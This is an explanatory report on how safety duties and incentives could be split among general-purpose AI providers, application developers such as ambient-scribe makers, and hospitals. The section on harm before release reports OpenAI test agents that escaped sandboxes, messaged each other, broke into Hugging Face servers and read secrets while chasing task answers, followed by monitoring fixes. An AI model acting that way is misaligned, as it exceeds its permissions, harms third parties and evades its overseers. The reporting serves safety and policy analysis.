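# Safety incentives for general-purpose AI models that other products are built on

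## What sits at the base of the AI stack, and who can make it safe?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as writing, translating and programming, and other companies build it into their own products. "Foundation model" means nearly the same thing. Most AI products run on one. The company whose name is on the product usually did not train the model, and the company that did often knows little about what the product is for. A government that wants such products to be safe has to decide whether to place duties on the company that trained the model, the businesses that build on it and use it, or both. This decision is hard because a duty on one company also changes how much effort the others make.

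Our running example is software that writes doctors' notes, known in the trade as an ambient scribe. A microphone picks up the conversation between doctor and patient, the software transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note for the doctor to correct and sign. The scribe company typically adapts a model it bought from another company. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East essay by a researcher who models AI regulation mathematically, starts with much the same example.

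### From the chips to the clinic

The AI stack is the set of layers that a product like this rests on. At the bottom are chips and cloud computing, where a few companies hold most of the market. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts one firm's share of specialised AI chips at about 86 percent and the top three cloud companies' share of their market at 63 percent. These companies decide who gets computing power but have almost no say in what a clinical note contains, so the general-purpose model is the lowest layer at which anyone decides how the product will behave.

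The model provider is the company that trains the model and offers it to others. It picks the training data and does the safety training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests and handle others with care. It also runs general tests before release and adds safeguards such as filters that block certain outputs. But it does not see how the model is used in the clinic. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older AI systems, where developer and customer usually worked together on one known task and could foresee most of what might go wrong.

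The next layer is the application developer, here the scribe company. It chooses the model, writes the standing instructions (the prompt) and may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on medical examples. It is also responsible for clinical checks, the screen on which the doctor reviews the draft, and error monitoring. But it cannot inspect the model it builds on. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that independent safety checks were difficult because the models are proprietary, which left only the outputs to examine.

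A small experiment separates the work of these two companies unusually well. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) fed transcripts of simulated ward rounds to several models and rewrote the prompt three times to address errors doctors had marked. On the one case used for this, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 57 to 69 percent, though it had reached 74 percent one version earlier, and a rival model got worse under the rewrites. They then kept the final prompt and, on five cases, switched to the provider's next release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy rose from 69 to 80 percent, mostly because the newer model left out fewer facts. Another model that had done about as well became unavailable halfway through. With only five simulated cases and two long-superseded models, these results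 can't be used to estimate today's error rates. Still, the application team gained about twelve points from its own work and eleven from somebody else's upgrade, and it had no control over when a model would disappear.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital, is at the top. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* broadly shows what a deployer can do: appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, train staff, check that the product works with different accents, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Staff must approve every output before anyone acts on it. NHS organisations may still be liable when something goes wrong, though they can shift some of the cost to suppliers by contract. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says clinicians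 remain professionally responsible for what the scribe collects.

It is unclear how much protection the doctor's review gives. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors changed nothing in 15 percent of the 960 drafts for which the vendor supplied editing data. Some of those drafts were presumably fine as they stood. But the average share of words changed ranged from 2 percent for one doctor to 69 percent for another, a difference that is hard to explain by the quality of the drafts alone.

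Real supply chains are more complicated than this. Wang and colleagues note that some firms in between adapt models for a particular field or build them into larger systems, and that after fine-tuning nobody can cleanly separate the original model's contribution from the adapting firm's. A company can also operate at several layers. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot.

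### Renting a model and downloading one

An application developer can get a model in two ways. The more common is to pay for access through an interface (an API). The scribe company sends the transcript to computers that the provider or a cloud partner runs, and a draft note comes back. The provider keeps some control over the model throughout. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company monitors use and can slow, suspend or end a customer's access. It also sets conditions for high-risk uses, including that a qualified person must review any treatment or dose the model recommends before it reaches a patient. A scribe that only records what the doctor said may well fall outside that condition, but the distinction is less clear than it seems, because one draft in the Davis pilot contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that was not part of the doctor's plan.

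The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and change. The scribe company can then keep patient data on its own machines, and no supplier can cut it off. But the provider cannot see how the model is used or take it back. Fast Company Middle East recounts two events from the summer of 2026 that show the contrast. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot published the full weights of its Kimi K3, which no such order could recall once people had downloaded them.

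### How few companies supply the models

Two surveys found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive most of the money businesses spend on AI models. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of business spending on model interfaces at 55 percent, OpenAI's at 31 percent, Google's at 9 percent and all others' at 5 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies around the start of the year. It found OpenAI in front with about 56 percent of model spending, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The surveys differ in date and method, so they may both be right, but the exact order of the companies is not reliable.

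Usage is less concentrated than spending. Akimitsu found that in July 2026 the largest provider had only 19 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Competition authorities measure concentration with an index that adds up the squares of the market shares. OpenRouter's market scores about 1,150, equivalent to roughly nine firms of equal size, while Menlo's three shares give about 4,070, or two and a half firms. Much of the gap comes from cheap open-weight models. Chinese ones made up about two thirds of OpenRouter's activity, and Menlo Ventures estimates that open-source models account for 19 percent of business usage but 4 percent of spending. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* also reports that companies are turning to these cheaper models for tasks that do not need the best model. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so its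 figures probably overstate how widely usage is spread. Even so, a duty that applied only to the three big sellers would cover most of the spending but miss a good deal of the usage.

The AI stack widens fast above the model providers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 providers and used public documents to trace ties among about 9,700 organisations. It found that ties between companies have grown more concentrated even as more companies join. This is largely because of costs. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains that training a leading model is very expensive but running it for one more customer is cheap, so the biggest seller has the lowest cost per use. Vipra and Korinek see a possible safety benefit in this concentration, since a provider with few rivals is under less pressure to rush,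 but they also warn that a fault in one model turns up at once everywhere the model is used.

### Who pays, and who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Three ideas from economics and law recur in this debate. The first is the externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the bargain. The model provider sells to the scribe company, which sells to the hospital, and the patient who gets the wrong dose signed neither contract. Some of the cost comes back to the hospital through complaints and lawsuits. Less of it reaches the scribe company, and almost none reaches the provider unless a contract or a law passes it on.

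Free riding means spending less on safety because someone else will make up the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model tends to miss medication changes in long conversations, and that forty scribe companies have built on it. The fault costs each company $150,000 in lost business. A checking tool would cost each of them $200,000, so none buys one. The provider could fix the fault through training for $2 million. Together the companies lose $6 million, three times the price of the repair, but none will pay $2 million to avoid a $150,000 loss, and each would benefit if the others paid. The provider will make the repair only if it can charge for it or fears losing customers.

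The legal idea is that the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. Guido Calabresi's work on accident law calls this party the cheapest cost avoider. In the invented case it is plainly the provider, which can prevent the harm for $2 million, while forty separate tools would cost $8 million. But if the harm comes from an abbreviation that one clinic's doctors use in an unusual sense, the hospital can fix it with a line in a template, and the provider will never hear of it. The cheapest cost avoider therefore has to be identified for each precaution, not for "AI harm" as a whole. Even then, courts may not follow the principle, since as Wang and colleagues observe, liability usually stops at harms that a company could foresee. People don't sue a telephone maker, for example, over a crime planned by phone.

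Fast Company Middle East's essayist goes further and thinks it is a mistake to look for one best-placed company, because a safe product needs work at several layers and each company responds to what the law requires of the others. He compares this to food safety, where suppliers may relax if the law makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of suppliers. In his mathematical model, a weak rule that covers only applications can make the product less safe than no rule would. This objection doesn't refute the cheapest-avoider principle, but where duties should fall also depends on how each one changes what everyone else does.

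### Errors, misuse and dangerous models

The answer depends a good deal on the kind of harm. Everyday errors are the most familiar kind. Doctors in the Davis pilot rated 356 of the scribe's drafts and found omissions in 18 percent and made-up content in 11.5 percent. About one draft in twenty contained an error that could have done serious harm if nobody had caught it, such as a wrong dose or a diabetes diagnosis that the patient did not have. The doctors were volunteers judging their own notes, and the software dated from 2024. A larger evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites, found made-up content in 1.5 percent of nearly 13,000 sentences. Because a note has many sentences, the share of notes affected can be much higher. Errors like these are frequent and mostly small, somebody who was in the room can spot them,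 and every company in the chain can help reduce them.

Deliberate misuse is a different problem, because the scribe company can't control how people use general-purpose models outside its product. The model inside the scribe may also contain a lot of information about chemistry and biology. Wang and colleagues describe the worry that such models could make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, though anyone trying would still need materials and laboratory skill. The scribe company can restrict its product to writing notes, as NHS England expects suppliers to do. That helps prevent misuse of the scribe, but a person looking for help with a weapon would use a chatbot or a downloaded model instead, and the victims would have no contract with any company in the chain.

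A model's own capabilities or behaviour can also cause large-scale harm, without a malicious user and perhaps without any product. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing unreleased models. According to the news reports that Cen and colleagues collected, the models escaped the test environment, found a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. There was no application developer to regulate or deployer to train, so apart from Hugging Face's own defences, only OpenAI's precautions could have helped.

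## Which dangers are best dealt with in the model itself?

The Hugging Face break-in is an extreme example. Model-level duties are legal duties that apply to a model's provider whatever the model is later used for, and the broader case for them rests on four claims. First, one flaw in a model reaches many products. Second, the companies that build those products often can't see or repair the flaw. Third, dangerous abilities come from training, so rules about applications don't cover people who misuse the model directly. Fourth, some harm happens before any application exists. The evidence for these claims varies widely in quality.

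### One flaw, many products

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same concern as Vipra and Korinek, that faults can spread from one model to many products. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured a related problem, how often two models give the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards, on which 349 and 71 language models had answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. On the smaller leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Some of this agreement is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate two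 models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even when the models came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated what this does to job applicants. Suppose twenty firms rank the same people and each interviews its top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 percent. When each firm used a language model picked at random, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview, though some may have been a poor fit. If all twenty firms used the same model, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter.

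More capable models seem to be worse in this respect. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared their quirks, meaning the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. Averaging over many traders removes only the quirks they don't share. If quirks have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N traders is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ², and only the first term shrinks as N grows. In these data ρ was about 0.5, so adding more models could remove at most about half of a single model's variance. The correlation rose with the models' general ability. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, though 21 pairs of models are too few to rule out a small one.

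So much of the similarity is between models from different providers, presumably because they train on overlapping data with similar methods. A scribe company can't avoid the shared mistakes by changing supplier, and a duty that made one provider careful would leave the same mistakes in the other providers' models. This favours duties on all the leading providers over duties on one or two. A provider may also struggle to remove a flaw that comes from data the whole industry uses.

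These studies compare bare models, and it is less clear how many of a model's flaws survive in a finished product. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied this in much earlier models. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people. Results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. Failures were more alike when developers trained only a thin final layer on top than when they retrained the model for the task. A scribe company that only writes a prompt changes less of the model than either method does, so its product may well inherit more of the model's flaws, but the experiments did not cover prompting.

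Researchers also disagree about how much shared failure matters. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that a group can make worse decisions overall when everyone adopts one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. Raghavan later became less worried. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. They concede that many different algorithms together hold more information than one. They argue that a single system combining them all could match this, but they are unsure whether anyone can build it in practice.

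Their argument is mainly about hiring, and it works less well for safety. When one applicant is rejected, another gets the job, but nobody benefits from a missed allergy. Still, correlation by itself does not raise the average number of errors. It makes a second opinion less useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a test by Nogueira and colleagues of twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. A hospital that has one model check another's notes may also gain less than it expects.

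### Flaws that application developers inherit

Some flaws do not show in any single output. A doctor who reads one recommendation, for example, can't tell whether a richer patient would have got a different one. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models sometimes changed their advice between versions, and recommended scans such as CT more often for patients with high incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for others, and that the patterns held in all nine models.

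But the Mount Sinai researchers found this by comparing outputs, without the weights or the training data, so a large application developer or a regulator could find such flaws with the same kind of test. Switching models sometimes helps as well. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese models and found that one was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of the teaching cases it wrote.

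Finding out where a flaw comes from is harder. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A scribe company that bought one to check the other would get little independent checking. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes a related risk in distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, usually larger one. Weaknesses that attackers can exploit may pass to the new model along with the skills, and current security tests can't distinguish a market full of models related in this way from a diverse one.

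Application developers are weakest at fixing problems, though they can still do a lot. In another Mount Sinai study, researchers slipped made-up diseases, lab values or symptoms into 300 simulated cases. With no precautions, the six models tested went along with the false detail in as many as 83 percent of cases, Medical Economics (2025) reports. A one-line warning in the prompt cut these errors nearly in half but did not eliminate them, according to HIT Consultant (2025).

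The remaining danger may be related to how providers train their models. Danielle Bitterman's team tested five models on questions about drug safety. In Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, she says that general-purpose models tend to put helpfulness above critical thinking, and that healthcare needs much more emphasis on avoiding harm. A provider largely sets that balance once for all its customers, from novelists to hospitals. The scribe company can try to shift it with a prompt, but can't redo the training.

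*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much a developer can reduce errors, and how unpredictable the results are. The team works at Tortus AI, which sells this kind of software. They tried 18 set-ups on 25 consultations each and had doctors check every sentence. Between two versions of the prompt, major made-up statements fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. Having the model extract the facts before it wrote the note sounded just as sensible, but major made-up statements rose from four to 25. The counts are small, but a developer would not have guessed the direction of that change, and the provider might not have either. A provider can change the model itself because it has the weights and the training data, but even it can't reliably predict what a change will do.

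### Dangerous abilities and direct misuse

A model that can find security holes in software can do so for a company that wants to patch them or for a thief. The model gains this ability in training and has it whether or not any lawful product uses it, so limiting an AI scribe to writing notes does not stop people from misusing the underlying model elsewhere.

This argument rests mostly on how the technology works, and the evidence for it is indirect, including some from the July incident. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that, for the test, it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that normally stop customers from using the models for high-risk cyber work. The models then broke into real systems. The ordinary safeguards block such an ability without removing it from the model, so anyone who gets around them can use it in full.

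The claim is too broad in one respect, because many people who misuse a model do so through a chatbot, which is an application. Application-level rules that covered chatbots would apply to these people too. The rules would then mainly leave out people who rent a model through a programming interface or run their own copy.

Blocking abilities in the model can also hamper defenders, as it did Hugging Face during the attack. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against such safeguards, but for this task they hindered only the victim, because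 the attacker was under no such restriction.

OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme through which security teams can apply for wider access. This solution depends on the provider knowing who the customer is. A provider can identify people who rent its model, but the model can't identify them from the text of a request, and nobody checks the identity of people who download a model. So for abilities that help attackers and defenders equally, controlling access is often the provider's most useful tool. How long that helps depends on how soon other models develop comparable abilities. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects many models, including open-source ones, to do so soon. If they do, a duty on a few leading providers would mainly give defenders time to prepare.

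### Harm before there is a product

According to the same account, in May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. They worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, in test computers that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet and mostly from each other. Some agents found ways around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff closed some gaps and rebuilt the service, but the people in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed.

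The test measured how well models can exploit weak software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Agents that got stuck started looking for the answers elsewhere. From about July 10 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and where they thought the answers were likely to be. Many already had the correct answer by then but carried on because they wrongly believed the grading required more. The operation did not improve their scores.

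The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, reported it to the police and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know either until about a week after the breach. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company linked the alarm to the breach the next day.

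The damage was modest. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that others download from it, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that the same behaviour could have done much more damage in a hospital or a power grid. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their own models had broken into real systems during testing before release.

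Many model-level duties would not have helped here, and neither would application-level rules. The model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so a duty that begins when a company sells or publishes a model would not have applied to it. To cover a case like this, the duty has to begin during training and internal testing.

Inspection also has to cover more than the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it, and found that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI's customers were therefore using a much safer arrangement than its own researchers were. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own figures, and the second is probably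 too favorable because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. But they suggest that the failure was due as much to containment and supervision as to training, and an inspector who examined only the finished model would have missed those causes.

The changes OpenAI made afterwards give a fairly clear idea of what such a duty could require. It now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models in every training run and test in which they use tools, and it isolates risky work more strictly. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outside body could check that all these measures are in place without knowing which products might later use the model.

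### Harms that depend on the setting

The model is often the wrong place to deal with everyday errors, because the same behaviour can be right in one product and wrong in another. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes how Mount Sinai researchers inserted a single false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes, such as advice to "drink cold milk" for a patient with a bleeding gullet. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that nine leading models often passed such claims on. This is dangerous in a chatbot that advises patients. But an AI scribe is supposed to record what the doctor said, and if it silently dropped advice that seemed wrong, it would hide the doctor's mistake from everyone who read the note. A provider therefore can't train the model to respond in one way that suits both products.

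How much an error matters also depends on who uses the output. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors commented on AI summaries of patients' records. One summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the record said "moderate". That could lead to the wrong treatment, or have no effect if the doctor checks the original. The doctors complained more often about missing or confusing information than about invented information, and what counts as missing varies with the reader. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that users of another summary tool asked for more detail from their speciality. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, the reviewers had agreed on what belonged in a note, but they still judged that only 17 percent of the omissions could affect diagnosis or treatment.

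This makes a model's general error rate a poor guide to any particular product. Studies of medical summaries report rates of made-up content from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. A provider can make errors rarer everywhere, which helps a lot, but it can't decide how much detail a cardiologist needs or make sure a tired doctor reads the draft. Some critics of model-level duties base their whole case on examples like these.

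### Repairing many products at once

When a flaw is in the model, as in the example of the forty scribe companies, one repair also helps small companies that would never have found the problem. The flaw may also be easier to detect. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination in hiring would be simpler to trace if it came from one algorithm, because with many algorithms the outcome also depends on how they interact and on which firm hires first.

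Mistakes spread through the same channel. In market experiments by Ross and colleagues, when the models had accurate information, prices were closer to the true value when more of the traders were AI. The researchers then gave every trader eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured whether they obeyed planted text. A faulty update would differ in detail, but it would also push every product in the same direction at once.

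Updates can also remove protections that others rely on. A Stanford team found that safety warnings in AI models' answers to medical questions declined significantly between 2022 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*. Application developers who relied on those warnings had no say in the change. Similarly, a hospital that approved an AI scribe in March may have a different one under the same name in June. In ConsultantLive's *Mapping medical misinformation risks in the age of generative AI*, Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai says users need to keep testing models because providers keep retraining them, which can shift their performance.

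The scribe company can catch a bad update by first trying the new version on its own test consultations. To do that, it needs advance notice and continued access to the old version while it tests. A law that required providers to fix flaws quickly but not to announce the changes would leave doctors to discover the bad fixes.

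## Would model providers invest enough in safety without rules?

A provider can often repair a flaw once for all its customers, but that alone does not justify a law requiring the repair, because the provider may do the work for profit if a safer model sells for more. In the example of the forty scribe companies, the provider's incentive to repair the flaw depended on whether it could charge for the repair. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes this question mathematically and finds that a provider can usually charge for only part of the benefit.

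### How a provider earns money from safety

In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to m similar firms that compete with each other. They could be travel agencies whose chatbot may give customers bad legal advice about cancellations, or they could be scribe companies. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, measured by the amount of training data, n.
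2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training of its own to add, k.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and the market sets prices.

Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later steps.

The provider's data is general, so it helps a particular product less than the firm's own data does. A product's final safety is k + n^ρ, where k is the amount of the firm's own data, n is the amount of the provider's data, and ρ here measures how well the provider's data carries over, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.5, for example, 25 units of provider data add as much safety as 5 units of a firm's own data, but every firm gets that benefit.

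Each unit that a firm sells costs it a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where a is the cost that no amount of data removes, b is the size of the accident costs that data can reduce, and β is how quickly they fall. Accident costs are lost reputation and penalties, and in the basic model only the firms bear them. A firm loses A in profit when its cost per unit sold rises by one. A unit of safety data costs a firm λ and the provider λ_p.

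A firm adds data until the last unit saves it as much in accidents as the unit costs, which happens when βbA/(k + n^ρ)^(β+1) = λ. Solving for final safety gives the firm's target:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Each firm adds only enough safety work to reach this target. If the provider does more, each firm does that much less, and the product is no safer unless the provider's work alone exceeds the target.

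The provider earns from safety only through the fee a firm pays to use its model. They bargain over the fee, and the provider gets a share φ of the firm's gain from using the model, where φ measures the provider's bargaining power. A safer model raises that gain and therefore the fee. But the provider pays for training before it bargains, so it bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, which economists call a hold-up problem.

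### A worked example

Suppose 20 firms pay flat subscription fees and the two sides split gains equally (m = 20, φ = 0.5). A unit of data costs 1 for the provider and for each firm (λ = λ_p = 1). Let β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and bA = 10,000. Each firm's target is then √10,000 = 100, and n units of provider data are worth √n to each firm.

When the provider has 25 units, one more would save each firm about 0.1, or 2 across all twenty. The provider would get half of that, which just covers the unit's cost, so it stops. The companies together would do best at 100 units, where one more saves the firms 1 in total, equal to its cost. As long as firms still top up, the provider chooses n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)), which is 5² = 25 here. Removing φ from the formula gives the jointly best amount, 10² = 100.

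Each firm adds 95 if the model has 25 units of safety and 90 if it has 100. The provider pays for one unit fewer than the model has, because Tsoy counts the model's original safety as the first unit. The total cost is therefore 20 × 95 + 24 = 1,924, although 20 × 90 + 99 = 1,899 would have bought the same safety. Going from 25 units to 100 would cost the provider 75 and save the firms 100 in total, but the provider would get only 50 back in fees. The firms would gladly cover the remaining 25, but each bargains alone.

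In this example, the provider does a quarter of the safety training it should, but the products are just as safe and little more than 1 percent of the total cost is wasted.

How providers charge also affects how much they invest. A fee per token (the unit of text in which providers bill) raises the firm's cost on each sale and loses it business, so a fee that earns the provider a dollar costs the firm more than a dollar. That leaves less profit for the two to share. If the firms' products are fairly close substitutes (0.6 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), per-token billing cuts the provider's investment in the example from 25 to about 13. Real contracts are often closer to per-token billing. *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, an NDTV Profit article on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, notes that the company's revenue is largely consumption-based.

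### When the shortfall makes products less safe

A provider's underinvestment lowers final safety if a provider that kept the whole gain from its work would have passed the firms' target without their help. This requires many customers, because the benefit of the provider's work grows with their number. The figures here hold bA at 10,000, which is a simplification because firms in a more crowded market each sell less. With 300 firms, a provider that kept the whole gain would bring safety to about 114. A provider that keeps half stops at 75, and the firms raise safety only to their target of 100. Above 400 firms, even a provider that keeps half passes 100, and the firms add nothing. With 800 firms, that provider brings safety to 126, compared with 159 if it kept the whole gain.

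Safety also suffers when firms can't add to the provider's safety work, as when a scribe company can't retrain the model it rents. The formula for the provider's investment then becomes n = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ)). If the original 20 firms could add nothing, the provider would invest far more than before, about 1,357 units, because its customers would depend on it. But final safety would still fall from 100 to 37, and even a provider that kept the whole gain would raise it only to 46. Most of the loss comes from the firms' missing work, which general data replaces poorly.

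Competition between the firms, however, encourages them to invest more in safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. With 20 firms and the same degree of substitution as above, each firm chooses a target of 100, but a target of about 33 would maximise the industry's total profit. If the benefit to buyers is also counted, the best target is about 89. The firms do too much by both measures, but neither includes the harm that accidents do to people. Competition also works against safety, because a firm that sells less in a crowded market has less reason to invest in it.

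### Fines and subsidies

A fine for accidents raises b, and a subsidy for safety work lowers λ or λ_p. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to the example with 20 firms.

| Case | Provider's data | Each firm adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 25 | 95 | 100 |
| Fines double b | 25 | 136 | 141 |
| Subsidy halves the firms' data cost | 6 | 139 | 141 |
| Subsidy halves the provider's data cost | 100 | 90 | 100 |

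The fines make products safer, but the firms do all the extra work. As long as firms add safety work of their own, the provider's data only saves them training costs, which a fine does not change. The subsidy to firms even makes the provider cut back, because the firms' own work becomes cheaper and the provider can charge less for sparing them that work. The subsidy to the provider removes the waste but leaves safety unchanged. It costs the government about 50 and leaves the companies about 75 better off, so a tax on them could pay for it. Once firms have stopped adding their own safety work, subsidising the provider does raise safety.

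Fines also reduce the profit from using AI and may slow its adoption. Legal safety floors have the same drawback in this model, though they never reduce investment.

Subsidies may work less well in practice. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a provider and two competing firms that fine-tune its model. It finds that subsidies for computing power help consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. The analysis covers product quality in general, and the result may differ for safety.

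### What the model leaves out

Tsoy restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as safety data grows. It therefore applies to omissions in clinical notes, but not to the Hugging Face break-in or help with weapons. The model also assumes that firms are similar and enforcement is perfect. A regulator that misses most accidents would need much larger fines to achieve the results in the table.

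The least realistic assumption is that there is only one provider. Akimitsu reports a concentration index of only about 490 for the organisations that produced leading models in 2025, equivalent to about twenty organisations of equal size. Tsoy argues in an appendix that more providers would lower fees without changing investment, because a rival's offer changes what a firm pays but not what it gains from a little more safety. This holds only if switching providers is costly, since price competition would otherwise prevent providers from recovering the cost of their safety work. The extension also assumes that providers do not race to release first.

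### Harm to people outside the contract

Firms in the model respond to the accident costs they bear, but much harm never costs them anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the consent of the people shown. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace.

In the worked example, if outsiders suffered three times as much from accidents as the firms did, the full cost would be 40,000, of which the firms would bear only 10,000. With sales held fixed, the best target would be 200, but the firms would still stop at 100. Tsoy points out that lower accident costs also lead firms to sell more, so more safety work could increase total harm if much of the harm is of a kind that training can't reduce.

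Misuse is a clear case of harm to outsiders. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's prospectus describes how the company caught a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025 using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few attempts succeeded.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that safety research is expensive at the start and that much of the benefit goes to others, including competitors. For example, if a provider pays to discover a better training method, its rivals can copy the method once it is public.

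### Races between providers

While a provider tests its model, a competitor may release first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs moving from AI that automates AI programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market, but all three bear the added risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent.

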